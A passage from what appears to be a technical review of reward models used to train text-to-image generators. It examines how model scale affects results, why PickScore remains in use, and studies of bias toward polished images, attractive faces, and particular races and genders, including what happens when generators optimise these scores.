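| Size of reward model | Accuracy on outside datasets | FLUX.1-dev after training | Seedream 3.0 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
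| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

How large a reward model needs to be seems to depend on the generator. The smallest reward model provides more than half of the total gain for FLUX.1-dev but less than a tenth for Seedream 3.0. When the reward model grew from 8 to 26 billion parameters, the full version of Seedream gained 3.2 points and a smaller version gained 1.8.

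### Verdicts in words

Other models give their judgement as text. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) presents UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 236,000 image and video examples. It can pick the better of two images or rate a single image, depending on the instructions. It is trained with the ordinary text-prediction loss, so it can learn from written explanations as well as choices.

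Comparing every pair of images takes a lot of computation when there are many images. A group of 24 contains 276 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the image shown first, takes 552 comparisons. Wang and colleagues find a good and a bad example for training with far fewer comparisons. They divide the images into pairs, compare the two images in each pair, and then rate every image on its own. They keep the highest-rated winner and the lowest-rated loser.

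*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends UnifiedReward with step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. Wizwand's *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I* lists Multimodal RewardBench 2 scores of 66.0% for the reasoning version and 59.8% for UnifiedReward, which is barely above PickScore.

Reward models that generate long answers take longer to score images. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per image for LLaVA-Reward, which generates no text, and 7.01 seconds for EvalAlign, which generates a long rationale. A training run can need scores for 1,152 images at every step, which would take about 7 minutes with LLaVA-Reward and more than two hours with EvalAlign if the images were scored one after another.

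### The Arena reward model

The reward model that Ban and colleagues published in October 2026 has a simple design at a much larger scale, with Qwen3.6-27B as its backbone. Each input consists of a fixed instruction, the prompt, one image and a closing marker, and a single linear layer turns the marker's features into a Bradley-Terry score. Inputs can be up to 8,192 tokens, including the image.

Ban and colleagues trained the model in one pass over about 5 million votes, with a little over 1,000 pairs per batch. To make the score less sensitive to low-level image statistics, they randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of every training image by up to 5%, shifted its hue slightly and added faint noise to each pixel. Without them, a model could learn that images with a certain colour cast or grain tend to win, perhaps because a popular generator produces them. A generator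 trained against the score could then copy that look.

They then tested whether training the reward model on more votes makes it a better reward for training an image generator. They took checkpoints from the reward model's training run, trained FLUX.2-dev with each, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the trained models' images with the base model's on 1,000 prompts. Each FLUX.2-dev training run also used rewards for following the prompt.

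| Pairs used to train the reward model | Approximate updates | Generator's win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 10 | 0.537 |
| 100 thousand | 100 | 0.607 |
| 500 thousand | 500 | 0.611 |
| 5.6 million | 5,500 | 0.642 |

The win rate rises at every step, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each rate is about 0.015, so 0.607 and 0.611 are effectively equal. Ban and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. The checkpoints differ in the number of updates as well as the amount of data. After 10 thousand pairs, the model had received only about ten updates, and its new linear layer had barely been trained. Several passes over the same pairs might have produced a much better reward. The test therefore measures the value of training longer on new votes, and most of the improvement came within the first 100 thousand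 pairs.

### Why PickScore is still a training reward

Replacing the Arena reward model with PickScore, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, lowered the win rate from 0.642 to 0.581. When GPT-5.4 judged the same two generators, the order reversed, with 0.611 for PickScore and 0.561 for the Arena model. The two judges disagreed in the same way about both later versions of the recipe. Ban and colleagues had used Gemini to select the best checkpoint from each run, but they did so for both reward models. The Arena model, with a backbone 27 times the size of PickScore's and about ten times as many votes, was clearly better at predicting people's choices on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but not consistently better for training a generator.

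One reason may be that training often needs only a rough ordering of images for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) used plain CLIP score as a reward and still improved a generator's counting and its matching of attributes to objects, both known weaknesses of CLIP. The method compares each image's score with the others in its group, so better images only have to score higher often enough. In a small check with ten counting prompts, CLIP scored the correct number higher.

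PickScore can also be easier to optimise than its closest rival. Shen and colleagues found that it converged faster and more steadily than HPS v2.1, an updated HPS v2, with similar image quality. In *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), raising PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3 also raised HPS v2, CLIP score and another measure of prompt faithfulness. HPS v2 and CLIP score share CLIP's weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

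PickScore is also practical because anyone can download it. Ban and colleagues chose it for the smaller version of their recipe, which they wanted others to reproduce. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it as one of five rewards, alongside programs that cover some of what CLIP misses by checking objects and written text. Training with a small model also leaves larger ones free for evaluation. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) trains generators with PickScore and CLIP score, then evaluates them with UnifiedReward and other models not used in training.

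## Testing the score for bias towards attractive faces and polished images

Reward models of every size learn from choices in which people weighed how an image looks against how well it fits the prompt. If people like vivid colours or attractive faces, a model that gives such images high scores is predicting their choices correctly. This causes problems when a user asks for a different look, or when researchers rank generators by a score that partly measures how attractive the generated faces are.

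### Looks against the prompt

Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes favours looks at the expense of the prompt, but it still uses the prompt, and people seem to want it to. Annotators compared the images that each score ranked highest out of a hundred. They preferred PickScore's top image to CLIP's in 71.3% of comparisons and to the LAION aesthetic predictor's in 85.1%. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, lost by the wider margin, so people apparently liked images chosen by looks alone the least.

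*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) examines which qualities drive an overall preference. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators. They rated each pair overall and separately for aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, style, the presence of the requested objects and their arrangement. The overall rating correlated strongly with every quality except the presence of the requested objects.

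People may still consider the prompt when they choose, since the arrangement of objects is part of it too. Good generators usually include the main objects, so two images rarely differ in this respect and it can't explain many choices. The same person also gave all the ratings for a pair, so a good general impression may have raised several of them at once. The raters' profession probably matters less, because a group of college students gave similar ratings on part of the data.

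Vision-language models weigh these qualities differently from people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings, unlike people's, correlated strongly with whether the image contained the requested objects. PickScore's overall judgements correlated with people's at 0.50, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for Claude. Replacing human annotators with a vision-language model could therefore produce a score that depends more on how closely the image follows the prompt but predicts people's choices less well.

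### Brightness, colour and detail

Reward models also differ in which visual qualities they favour. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared nine of them on inpainting, where a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. They produced 16 candidates for each masked picture, scored them with a reward model, and trained the generator to favour the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest. GPT-4 then rated the trained generators' images for brightness, complexity of composition and vividness of colour.

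| Generator | Reward model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPS v2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPS v2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPS v2 favours bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore favours dim, simple and muted ones. To look for the cause, they had GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each model's training data. In HPD v2, the preferred images scored 4.1 points higher for colour and 3.6 points higher for composition than the rejected ones. In Pick-a-Pic, the preferred and rejected images scored within 0.25 points of each other on all three qualities GPT-4 rated.

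The training data supports the conclusion about HPS v2 better than the one about PickScore. Pick-a-Pic's users showed almost no preference in either direction, so images from a generator trained with PickScore may look muted only when compared with images from a generator trained with HPS v2. Part of the gap in HPD v2 may come from its mix of generators, if the better ones happened to make more vivid pictures.

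*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) reports the opposite problem, that reward models fine-tuned from CLIP and BLIP score richly detailed, highly aesthetic images too low. Both findings could be true. Detail that the prompt doesn't mention may lower an image's similarity to a short prompt, even if the reward model has also learned to favour vivid images.

Ban and colleagues randomly changed brightness, contrast and saturation when training the Arena reward model, but these changes can't remove a shared preference among the voters for vivid pictures.

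### Requests for ugly, sad or abstract images

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that reward models represent an average taste that no particular user has. They accept that a general preference exists statistically and that a generator may reasonably follow it by default, but they object when a user explicitly asks for a blurred, garish or sad picture and gets a pretty one. Critics initially rejected Expressionism and abstract art for breaking the aesthetic rules of their day, and the Dadaists used ugliness to confront the First World War.

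Guo and colleagues also criticise how developers select the data. HPSv3's annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and its training used only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This makes the labels cleaner but discards the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes. Guo and colleagues worry that users will eventually adapt to the model's taste, which they call "reversed alignment".

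The test of the reward models used 300 photo captions. A language model rewrote each one to request qualities that annotation guidelines usually treat as bad, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt, and the reward models scored both against the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model was used to judge which image fitted that prompt better, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

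| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

CLIP and BLIP did better than every reward model, so the prompts were not too difficult for small models to match to images. However, the published figures imply that the unpolished image was the right answer in roughly nine out of ten pairs, so a model that favoured unpolished images regardless of the prompt would also have done well. The test is therefore better at detecting a bias towards polish than at measuring how well a model matches images to prompts.

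In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 gave the angry face a higher score than the happy one only 19% of the time. The rate was 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. HPS v2 did much better, at 70%, 64% and 88%, but still did worse than BLIP.

They also tested HPSv3 on 2,928 published photographs with features such as motion blur, grain or extreme exposure, which were probably deliberate. For each photograph, a generator made a clean image from a description that left out the style. HPSv3 then scored both images against a prompt that asked for the style. On average, it scored the clean image 5.9 points higher, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

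The evidence from paintings is weaker. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, lower than the averages for most of the recent image generators. But the paintings and the generated images had different prompts, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

The best reply to Guo and colleagues is that these faults vary widely between reward models, so learning from preferences doesn't make them inevitable. PickScore matched GPT-5-Chat on the rewritten prompts, although the scoring counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as choices of the original image. Guo and colleagues also tested a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained against PickScore. Its images for these prompts were more polished than the base model's, but its success rate at following the prompts was not significantly lower.

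Developers can also use a separate score for the prompt. Ban and colleagues combine their preference score with one score for requested content and another that penalises unwanted additions. Su and colleagues instead improve how the reward model itself interprets the prompt. This did little to lower LAION aesthetic scores, which were similar for generators trained against their model, against ImageReward, and against a version of their model without the added pairs of one image and two texts.

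However, adding a second score does not always work. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev, was trained with both HPS v2.1 and CLIP score, but for about 64% of the rewritten prompts, its image fitted the request no better than the image it made from the original caption. A faithfulness score needs enough weight to offset the preference for polish, and it has to cover style and mood, not just check for missing objects.

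Guo and colleagues argue that even if most users want conventionally attractive pictures, a generator can also serve those who want something else. They cite Google's Nano Banana, which makes high-quality conventional images but departed furthest from them when prompted to.

### Attractive faces in human rankings

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) examined facial attractiveness in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They first compared an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (released in 2022), which has misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, with an unattractive face from GPT-Image-2 (2026) that has no obvious faults. For the neutral prompt "a photo of a face", ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2.1 and MPS all scored the attractive face higher. HPS v2.1 gave it 0.30 and the other face 0.26. Multiplied by 100, that difference gives a prediction that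 about 98% of people would prefer the face with the faults.

This is a single chosen example, so Mannering and colleagues also tested whether people's own rankings have the same bias. They recruited 51 participants and kept 47 after excluding incomplete responses and people who withdrew consent. Each participant ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was, from 0 to 100.

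The main analysis uses only the two real photographs in each set, so differences between real and generated images cannot affect it. For each participant, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences over all sets. These averages tended to be positive under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference), whereas they would be spread around zero if attractiveness were unrelated to the rankings.

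The differences were larger when the instruction asked for aesthetic preference than when it asked about image quality (p = 0.028). This suggests that asking about quality reduces the bias but does not remove it. Fewer than 50 people were divided between the two instructions, so a larger study is needed to confirm the effect of the wording. Participants who took longer also tended to show less bias, but this was not statistically significant.

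The study has two weaknesses that more participants would not fix. People rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so having just ranked a face first may have led them to rate it as more attractive. The photographs may also have differed in quality. Flattering light can improve both a face and a photograph, so some participants may have favoured good photographs rather than attractive faces. The researchers checked that none of the real photographs was labelled blurry in CelebA-HQ, but this doesn't rule out differences in lighting or composition.

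### Effects on a simulated leaderboard

To see whether the bias could change a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues simulated Elo ratings from the participants' rankings. They made one team of less attractive real faces (average attractiveness rating 34.1) and another of more attractive generated faces (67.9). Over 10,000 simulations, each with the contests in a random order, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead. Under the usual Elo formula, this lead corresponds to winning about 67% of contests.

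They then reversed the selection, pairing more attractive real faces (63.5) with less attractive generated ones (53.7). The real faces led by only about 12 points, but the attractiveness gap was much smaller than before. Based on a straight line through the two results, the generated faces would be about 19 points ahead if both teams were equally attractive, which corresponds to winning 53% of contests. This rough estimate suggests that attractiveness mattered much more than whether a face was real.

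Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a vulnerability, and the 124 points do not measure how far any real leaderboard is wrong. They deliberately chose faces with a large attractiveness gap, while users of a real leaderboard also ask for landscapes, logos and animals. They also used the participants' own ratings to choose the faces for each team. If ranking a face highly made people rate it as more attractive, this selection would favour faces that had already won.

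### Editing one facial attribute at a time

If people rank attractive faces higher, reward models trained on their choices should score them higher too. Two photographs of different people differ in too many ways to test this directly, so Mannering and colleagues edited the same face repeatedly. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which turns an image into a code and back. Moving the code in a direction associated with an attribute, such as pale skin, strengthens or weakens that attribute in the picture.

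They applied four edits of random strength for each of 40 attributes to each of 100 faces, which gave 16,000 images. They scored every image with the prompt "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation between edit strength and score. One of the attributes is "attractive", a yes-or-no label in CelebA-HQ.

| Score | Correlation with attractiveness | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
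|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Not in top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Not in top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for four of the five reward models but was not among the top five for CLIP. PickScore and HPS v2.1 both started from versions of CLIP, so they probably acquired the bias during preference training. ImageReward's weaker correlation fits the wording experiment, since its annotation instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. But ImageReward also differs from the other models in its backbone and training images, so the instructions may not be the cause.

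Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with other prompts, including an empty one and descriptions that a language model wrote for each image. The detailed descriptions usually weakened the correlation between score and attractiveness, and removed it for ImageReward. For the other four reward models, the correlation remained with every prompt.

The edits may not isolate attractiveness. Editing a face along a direction learned from labelled photographs can also change traits that tend to accompany the label, such as age, face shape or makeup. PickScore's next strongest correlations were with "young" and "oval face", and HPS v2.1's scores fell as faces became "chubby". Some edits may also have produced cleaner images than others.

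Real photographs avoid the editing problem, and HPSv3's training data included them, so the researchers tested it on two sets of portraits with attractiveness labels. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 in both. They also used the 40 attributes in CelebA-HQ to predict HPSv3's scores with LASSO, a regression method that drops less useful attributes as a penalty increases. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, "wearing hat", dropped out at 0.25. These results support the finding from the edited faces, although attractive people may also have better-lit or more professional portraits.

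### Asking for an unattractive face

To measure what happens when a generator optimises the score, which a correlation does not show, Mannering and colleagues trained a model to predict how attractive a face is. They trained it on people's yes-or-no labels of real photographs. The model gives each face a value from 0 to 1 and matched 81% of the labels on held-out photographs.

Predicted attractiveness tended to rise both when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned against HPS v2.1 and when a generator of celebrity faces was fine-tuned against PickScore. But fine-tuning also removed some visible defects, and the attractiveness predictor may rate malformed faces lower. Part of the rise could therefore reflect better image quality.

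The prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" gives a clearer test because a more attractive face matches it less well. The researchers used ReNO, which adjusts a generator's starting noise, to raise the HPS v2.1 score. They ran 20 steps on 5,000 images from each generator.

| Generator | Predicted attractiveness before | After | HPS v2.1 score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.284 | 0.348 |
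| SDXL-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.282 | 0.309 |

PixArt-α's images matched the prompt for an unattractive face before optimisation and contradicted it afterwards. Their average HPS v2.1 score, multiplied by 100, rose by 6.4 points. For two images whose scores differ by that much, HPS v2.1 predicts that 99.8% of people would choose the higher-scoring one as the better response to the prompt.

In a smaller test, the researchers optimised 100 images for each of three prompts, which asked for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face. Predicted attractiveness rose for all three. HPS v2.1 was apparently rewarding attractive faces whatever the prompt asked for, as would happen if a large part of the score depended only on the image.

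### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For prompts that do not mention it, they adjust each score S using the predicted attractiveness A:

adjusted score = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose the two constants, β₀ and β₁, to minimise

squared change in the scores + λ × mutual information between A and the adjusted score

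Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals, while the second penalises any remaining dependence on attractiveness. The researchers set λ to eight times the variance of the scores.

This setting leaves some of the bias. Suppose attractiveness and scores both follow bell curves and the squared change is averaged over images. For a small correlation r, the mutual information is then about r²/2, and the minimum removes four-fifths of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.33 would fall to about 0.07.

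The results are close to that estimate. Mannering and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each of five generators, used 1,000 to fit the correction and tested it on the other 9,000. The correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across four reward models and all five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. Even before the correction, they were lower than those for the edited faces, probably because these images varied in many other ways and had more detailed prompts.

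In its present form, the correction would not remove the bias towards attractive faces from a leaderboard. The squared change is smallest when β₁ cancels the average effect of β₀A, so a generator's average score stays the same. Because Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction separately for each generator, a generator that makes more attractive faces on average would keep its advantage. A single correction fitted to images from all the generators could reduce that advantage.

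The correction also depends on the attractiveness predictor, which reflects the tastes of the people who labelled its training photographs. The researchers used the same predictor to make the correction and to test it, so the test would not reveal errors in the predictor. The test also didn't show whether the adjusted scores predict people's judgements of image quality better than the original scores. A generator trained to maximise the adjusted score might learn to make faces that people find attractive but that get low scores from the predictor.

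Some developers want the bias that this correction removes. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a "portrait reward" based on human ratings of facial attractiveness and realistic skin and hair. They use it alongside rewards for prompt faithfulness and general aesthetics because they consider general aesthetic training insufficient for pictures of people. Scoring attractiveness separately at least lets developers choose how much it counts, and leave it out when a user asks for a plain face.

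## Testing the score for racial and gender bias

For the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", a reward model should give about the same score to equally well-made pictures of a Black woman and a White man, since both can fit the prompt equally well. Otherwise, using the score to select images or train a generator will produce fewer pictures of one group for reasons unrelated to quality.

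### Comparing matched images

Researchers look for such differences with counterfactual tests. They collect sets of images that differ, as far as possible, only in the apparent race or gender of the person shown, and score every image in a set against the same prompt. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, ran this test on three collections of synthetic images. CausalFace contains faces, SocialCounterfactuals shows people at work, and PAIRS shows people in various professions and settings. The prompts named an occupation or described the person with a word such as "friendly" or "dishonest".

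They analysed the scores by regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

They first rescaled each model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each collection, so the coefficients are in standard deviations. Suppose that, for one prompt, pictures of White men average 0.4, White women 0.2, Black men 0 and Black women −0.4. With White men as the baseline, the coefficient for Black people, β₁, is −0.4 and the coefficient for women, β₂, is −0.2. Adding both to the baseline gives a predicted average of −0.2 for Black women. Their actual average is −0.4, so β₃, the extra penalty that applies only to Black women, is −0.2.

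The researchers also ranked the images in each matched set by score and averaged the ranks for each racial group. Average ranks can reveal a consistent order even when score differences are small, but they do not show the size of those differences.

A synthetic person has no race or gender, so the labels describe only appearance. Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that such categories oversimplify identity. The matching is also imperfect, because images in a set sometimes differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

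### Which groups get higher scores

HPS v2 and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". The pattern therefore looks more like a bonus that depends on the image and not on the prompt than a simple association between White people and good qualities.

VQAScore, which measures prompt faithfulness by the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes", instead ranked images of White people above those of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones, which does suggest an association between race and character. CLIP usually ranked images of Black people last. PickScore's racial differences were smaller than those of HPS v2 and ImageReward.

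Prompts that named an occupation accounted for an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the biggest score gaps between male and female faces. The models tended to score faces higher when their gender matched that of most workers in the job in the United States. But they also scored male faces higher for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, and did not score female faces higher for jobs held mostly by men.

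The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and surroundings also indicate the job. If a picture shows only a face, gender is one of the few clues to whether the person is a nurse, and a model trained on captioned images will use it. The score is therefore a reasonable guess about what pictures of nurses usually look like, but a poor measure of a particular picture's quality.

A second test of HPS v2 ranked racial groups in a different order. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, used the generator FLUX to make 100 images for every combination of 42 everyday actions and seven ethnic groups. They scored the images with prompts that did not mention ethnicity, such as "A person is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". With HPS v2.0, the original release, images of White people ranked last of the seven groups.

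Abdel Magid and colleagues cite the HPS v2 paper without naming a release, but a difference in release probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because White people also scored below average with HPS v2.1. Differences in the images and prompts are a more likely cause. Cai and colleagues used a different generator, did not match individual images, and asked about actions instead of traits and jobs. A reward model's ranking of racial groups therefore seems to depend heavily on the test.

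### Changing only the skin tone

Comparing edited versions of one picture avoids most of the differences between matched images. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) took 210 photographs of real faces from the FairFace collection and made the skin lighter or darker by 5, 10 or 15 units on a standard lightness scale, without changing the other pixels. This gave 1,470 images, including the originals. Xu did the same with 54 faces generated by Stable Diffusion XL, and scored all the images with the prompt "a photo".

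If a model is biased towards light skin, its score should keep rising as the skin gets lighter. If it penalises editing, the original should score highest and both lighter and darker versions should score lower. Xu also simulated selection by comparing the skin tone of the highest-scoring of four versions with that of a random pick, measured in degrees on a scale dermatologists use.

| Score | Average penalty for editing real faces | Effect of selection, synthetic faces | Effect of selection, real faces |
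|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.074 | 26.1° darker | No clear effect |
| PickScore | 0.088 | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| HPS v2 | −0.0008 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| ImageReward | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The LAION aesthetic predictor's results changed most strikingly between synthetic and real faces. On synthetic faces, it appeared to favour darker skin strongly, and selecting images by its score shifted skin tone by about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. On real faces, it gave the original image nearly the highest score and penalised changes in skin tone in either direction, favouring lighter skin only slightly.

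Xu attributes the result on synthetic faces to how Stable Diffusion XL renders different skin tones, including the lighting and composition. But each edit kept the composition fixed, so composition cannot explain why darkening a picture raised its score. Perhaps the generated faces were too bright and darkening them improved the exposure. The experiment shows that results on synthetic faces may not hold for real ones, but it does not show why.

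To check whether the penalty was specific to skin, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The aesthetic predictor and PickScore penalised this about as much as changes to the skin, so their penalty seems to come from altering the photograph and not from a preference about skin tone. But PickScore does not penalise every alteration, since it gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals.

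HPS v2 and ImageReward did not show a clear penalty for editing skin tone. Xu calls HPS v2's response negligible because it is about 90 times smaller than the aesthetic predictor's, but the models use different scales. PickScore's output includes a factor of 100, while HPS v2's normally does not. If Xu used raw outputs, as seems likely from the figures, HPS v2's −0.0008 becomes −0.08 on PickScore's scale, nearly as large as PickScore's 0.088 but in the opposite direction. Both effects are small, since a lead of 0.08 points raises the predicted preference from 50% to only 52%.

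HPS v2 was also the only model whose response clearly differed between the seven population groups in FairFace. It tended to give higher scores to lighter versions of White and Middle Eastern faces and to darker versions of Black faces. With about 30 photographs per group, the test could easily have missed differences in the other models.

Xu's findings are compatible with those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. Xu compares versions of one person's photograph, while the matched images show different people, who also differ in hair and facial features. A model could add a full point to every photograph of a White person and still score each person's unedited photograph above the edited versions. Xu's evidence for an editing penalty also comes from different models (PickScore and the aesthetic predictor) than the strongest racial rankings (HPS v2 and ImageReward).

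### How optimisation changes the people in an image

Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured what happens when a program raises the score. They used ReNO, the noise-adjusting method from the attractiveness tests, with three generators that make an image in one step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

To see whether race would change without any instruction, the researchers needed prompts that did not mention it and images that did not all show White people. Generators rarely produce a varied set from such prompts, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would. For a Black female doctor, for example, they made three reference pictures with FLUX. They adjusted the noise to make the result resemble these pictures, using a prompt for a female doctor for 200 steps and a prompt for a doctor for another 200. They repeated this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and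 two genders. The search sometimes failed, so the groups had unequal numbers of images.

The researchers classified the race and gender of people in images generated before and after optimisation. For reference, they used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which show people who reported their own race and gender. They converted the portraits into embeddings with CLIP and averaged the embeddings for each of eight groups. They then gave each generated image the label of the group whose average was most similar to the image's embedding.

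| Reward | Share of non-White images classified as White after optimisation |
|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

For both HPS v2 and ImageReward, more than 80% of the images of Black people became White by this measure, while images of White people nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the images of women into images classified as men, and CLIP did so for more than 26%.

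Alternatively, the unusual starting noise may have been fragile, so that any disturbance would return the image to the generator's default of a White person. The researchers partly tested this by running the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score. Images of non-White people then mostly kept their classification, and with HPS v2 and ImageReward some others changed to Black. If fragile noise were the only cause, the direction of the optimisation would not matter, so the reward models do seem to have pushed the images towards White people.

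The percentages are a less reliable measure of how biased each model is. ReNO's default settings give each reward a different weight, and the scores have different scales, so some rewards may simply have influenced the images more than others. The classifier must also put every image in one of eight groups, even if the face is ambiguous.

As a control, the researchers included an untrained reward that depends only on the amount of fine detail in the image. It should show how much optimisation changes an image when the reward has learned nothing about people. But the researchers say in the main text that this reward increases fine detail and in the supplement that it reduces it, so the control is hard to interpret. They also acknowledge that even this reward could favour certain kinds of image.

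In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for sexualised images. The prompts named a gender and sometimes a race, and most added an ordinary activity, as in "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". A classifier from Freepik sorted each image into one of four levels, and the researchers counted everything above the lowest level as unsafe. They also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, excluding the face.

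PickScore caused the largest increases, raising the share of unsafe images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The worst combination, PickScore with PixArt-α, raised the unsafe share by 25 points. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women, and this measurement does not depend on the classifier's judgement, which may be stricter for women's bodies than for men's. PickScore may have learned this difference from the sexualised images of women recorded as preferred in Pick-a-Pic.

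Mannering and colleagues found a different gender shift in their work on attractiveness. When they used ReNO to raise the HPS v2.1 score of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Most faces whose apparent age changed looked younger. Every face was classified as White before and after, so this test could not show a racial shift. But when they fine-tuned a generator of celebrity faces against PickScore, non-White faces commonly became White.

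### From image scores to video generators

Developers also use image reward models to train video generators, by scoring individual frames. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the same video generator with different reward models and compared the results with each reward model's gender preference. To measure that preference, they scored FLUX images of men and women against a prompt for "a person" and calculated the score difference in standard deviations. They also trained one reward model to prefer men and another to prefer women. Three vision-language models then labelled the people in the videos. Their labels agreed well with human labels for gender, but less well for ethnicity.

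| Reward model | Score for men minus score for women | Share of men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (base generator) | – | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The direction of the change matches the reward model's preference in every row, but the size of the change does not always match the strength of that preference. HPS v2.1 scores women only slightly higher than men, yet it reduced the share of men more than the model that Cai and colleagues had trained to prefer women did, so something other than the average gender gap must contribute. HPS v2.1 also gives attractive faces higher scores, and the results of Mannering and colleagues suggest that raising its score tends to make faces more feminine.

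The effect can also depend on the rest of the training setup. T2V-Turbo-V1, an existing video generator, was trained with HPS v2.1 and two video models as rewards. It shows men in 92% of its videos, compared with 88% for the generator it was built from. Training with HPS v2.1 alone had made a closely related generator show men much less often.

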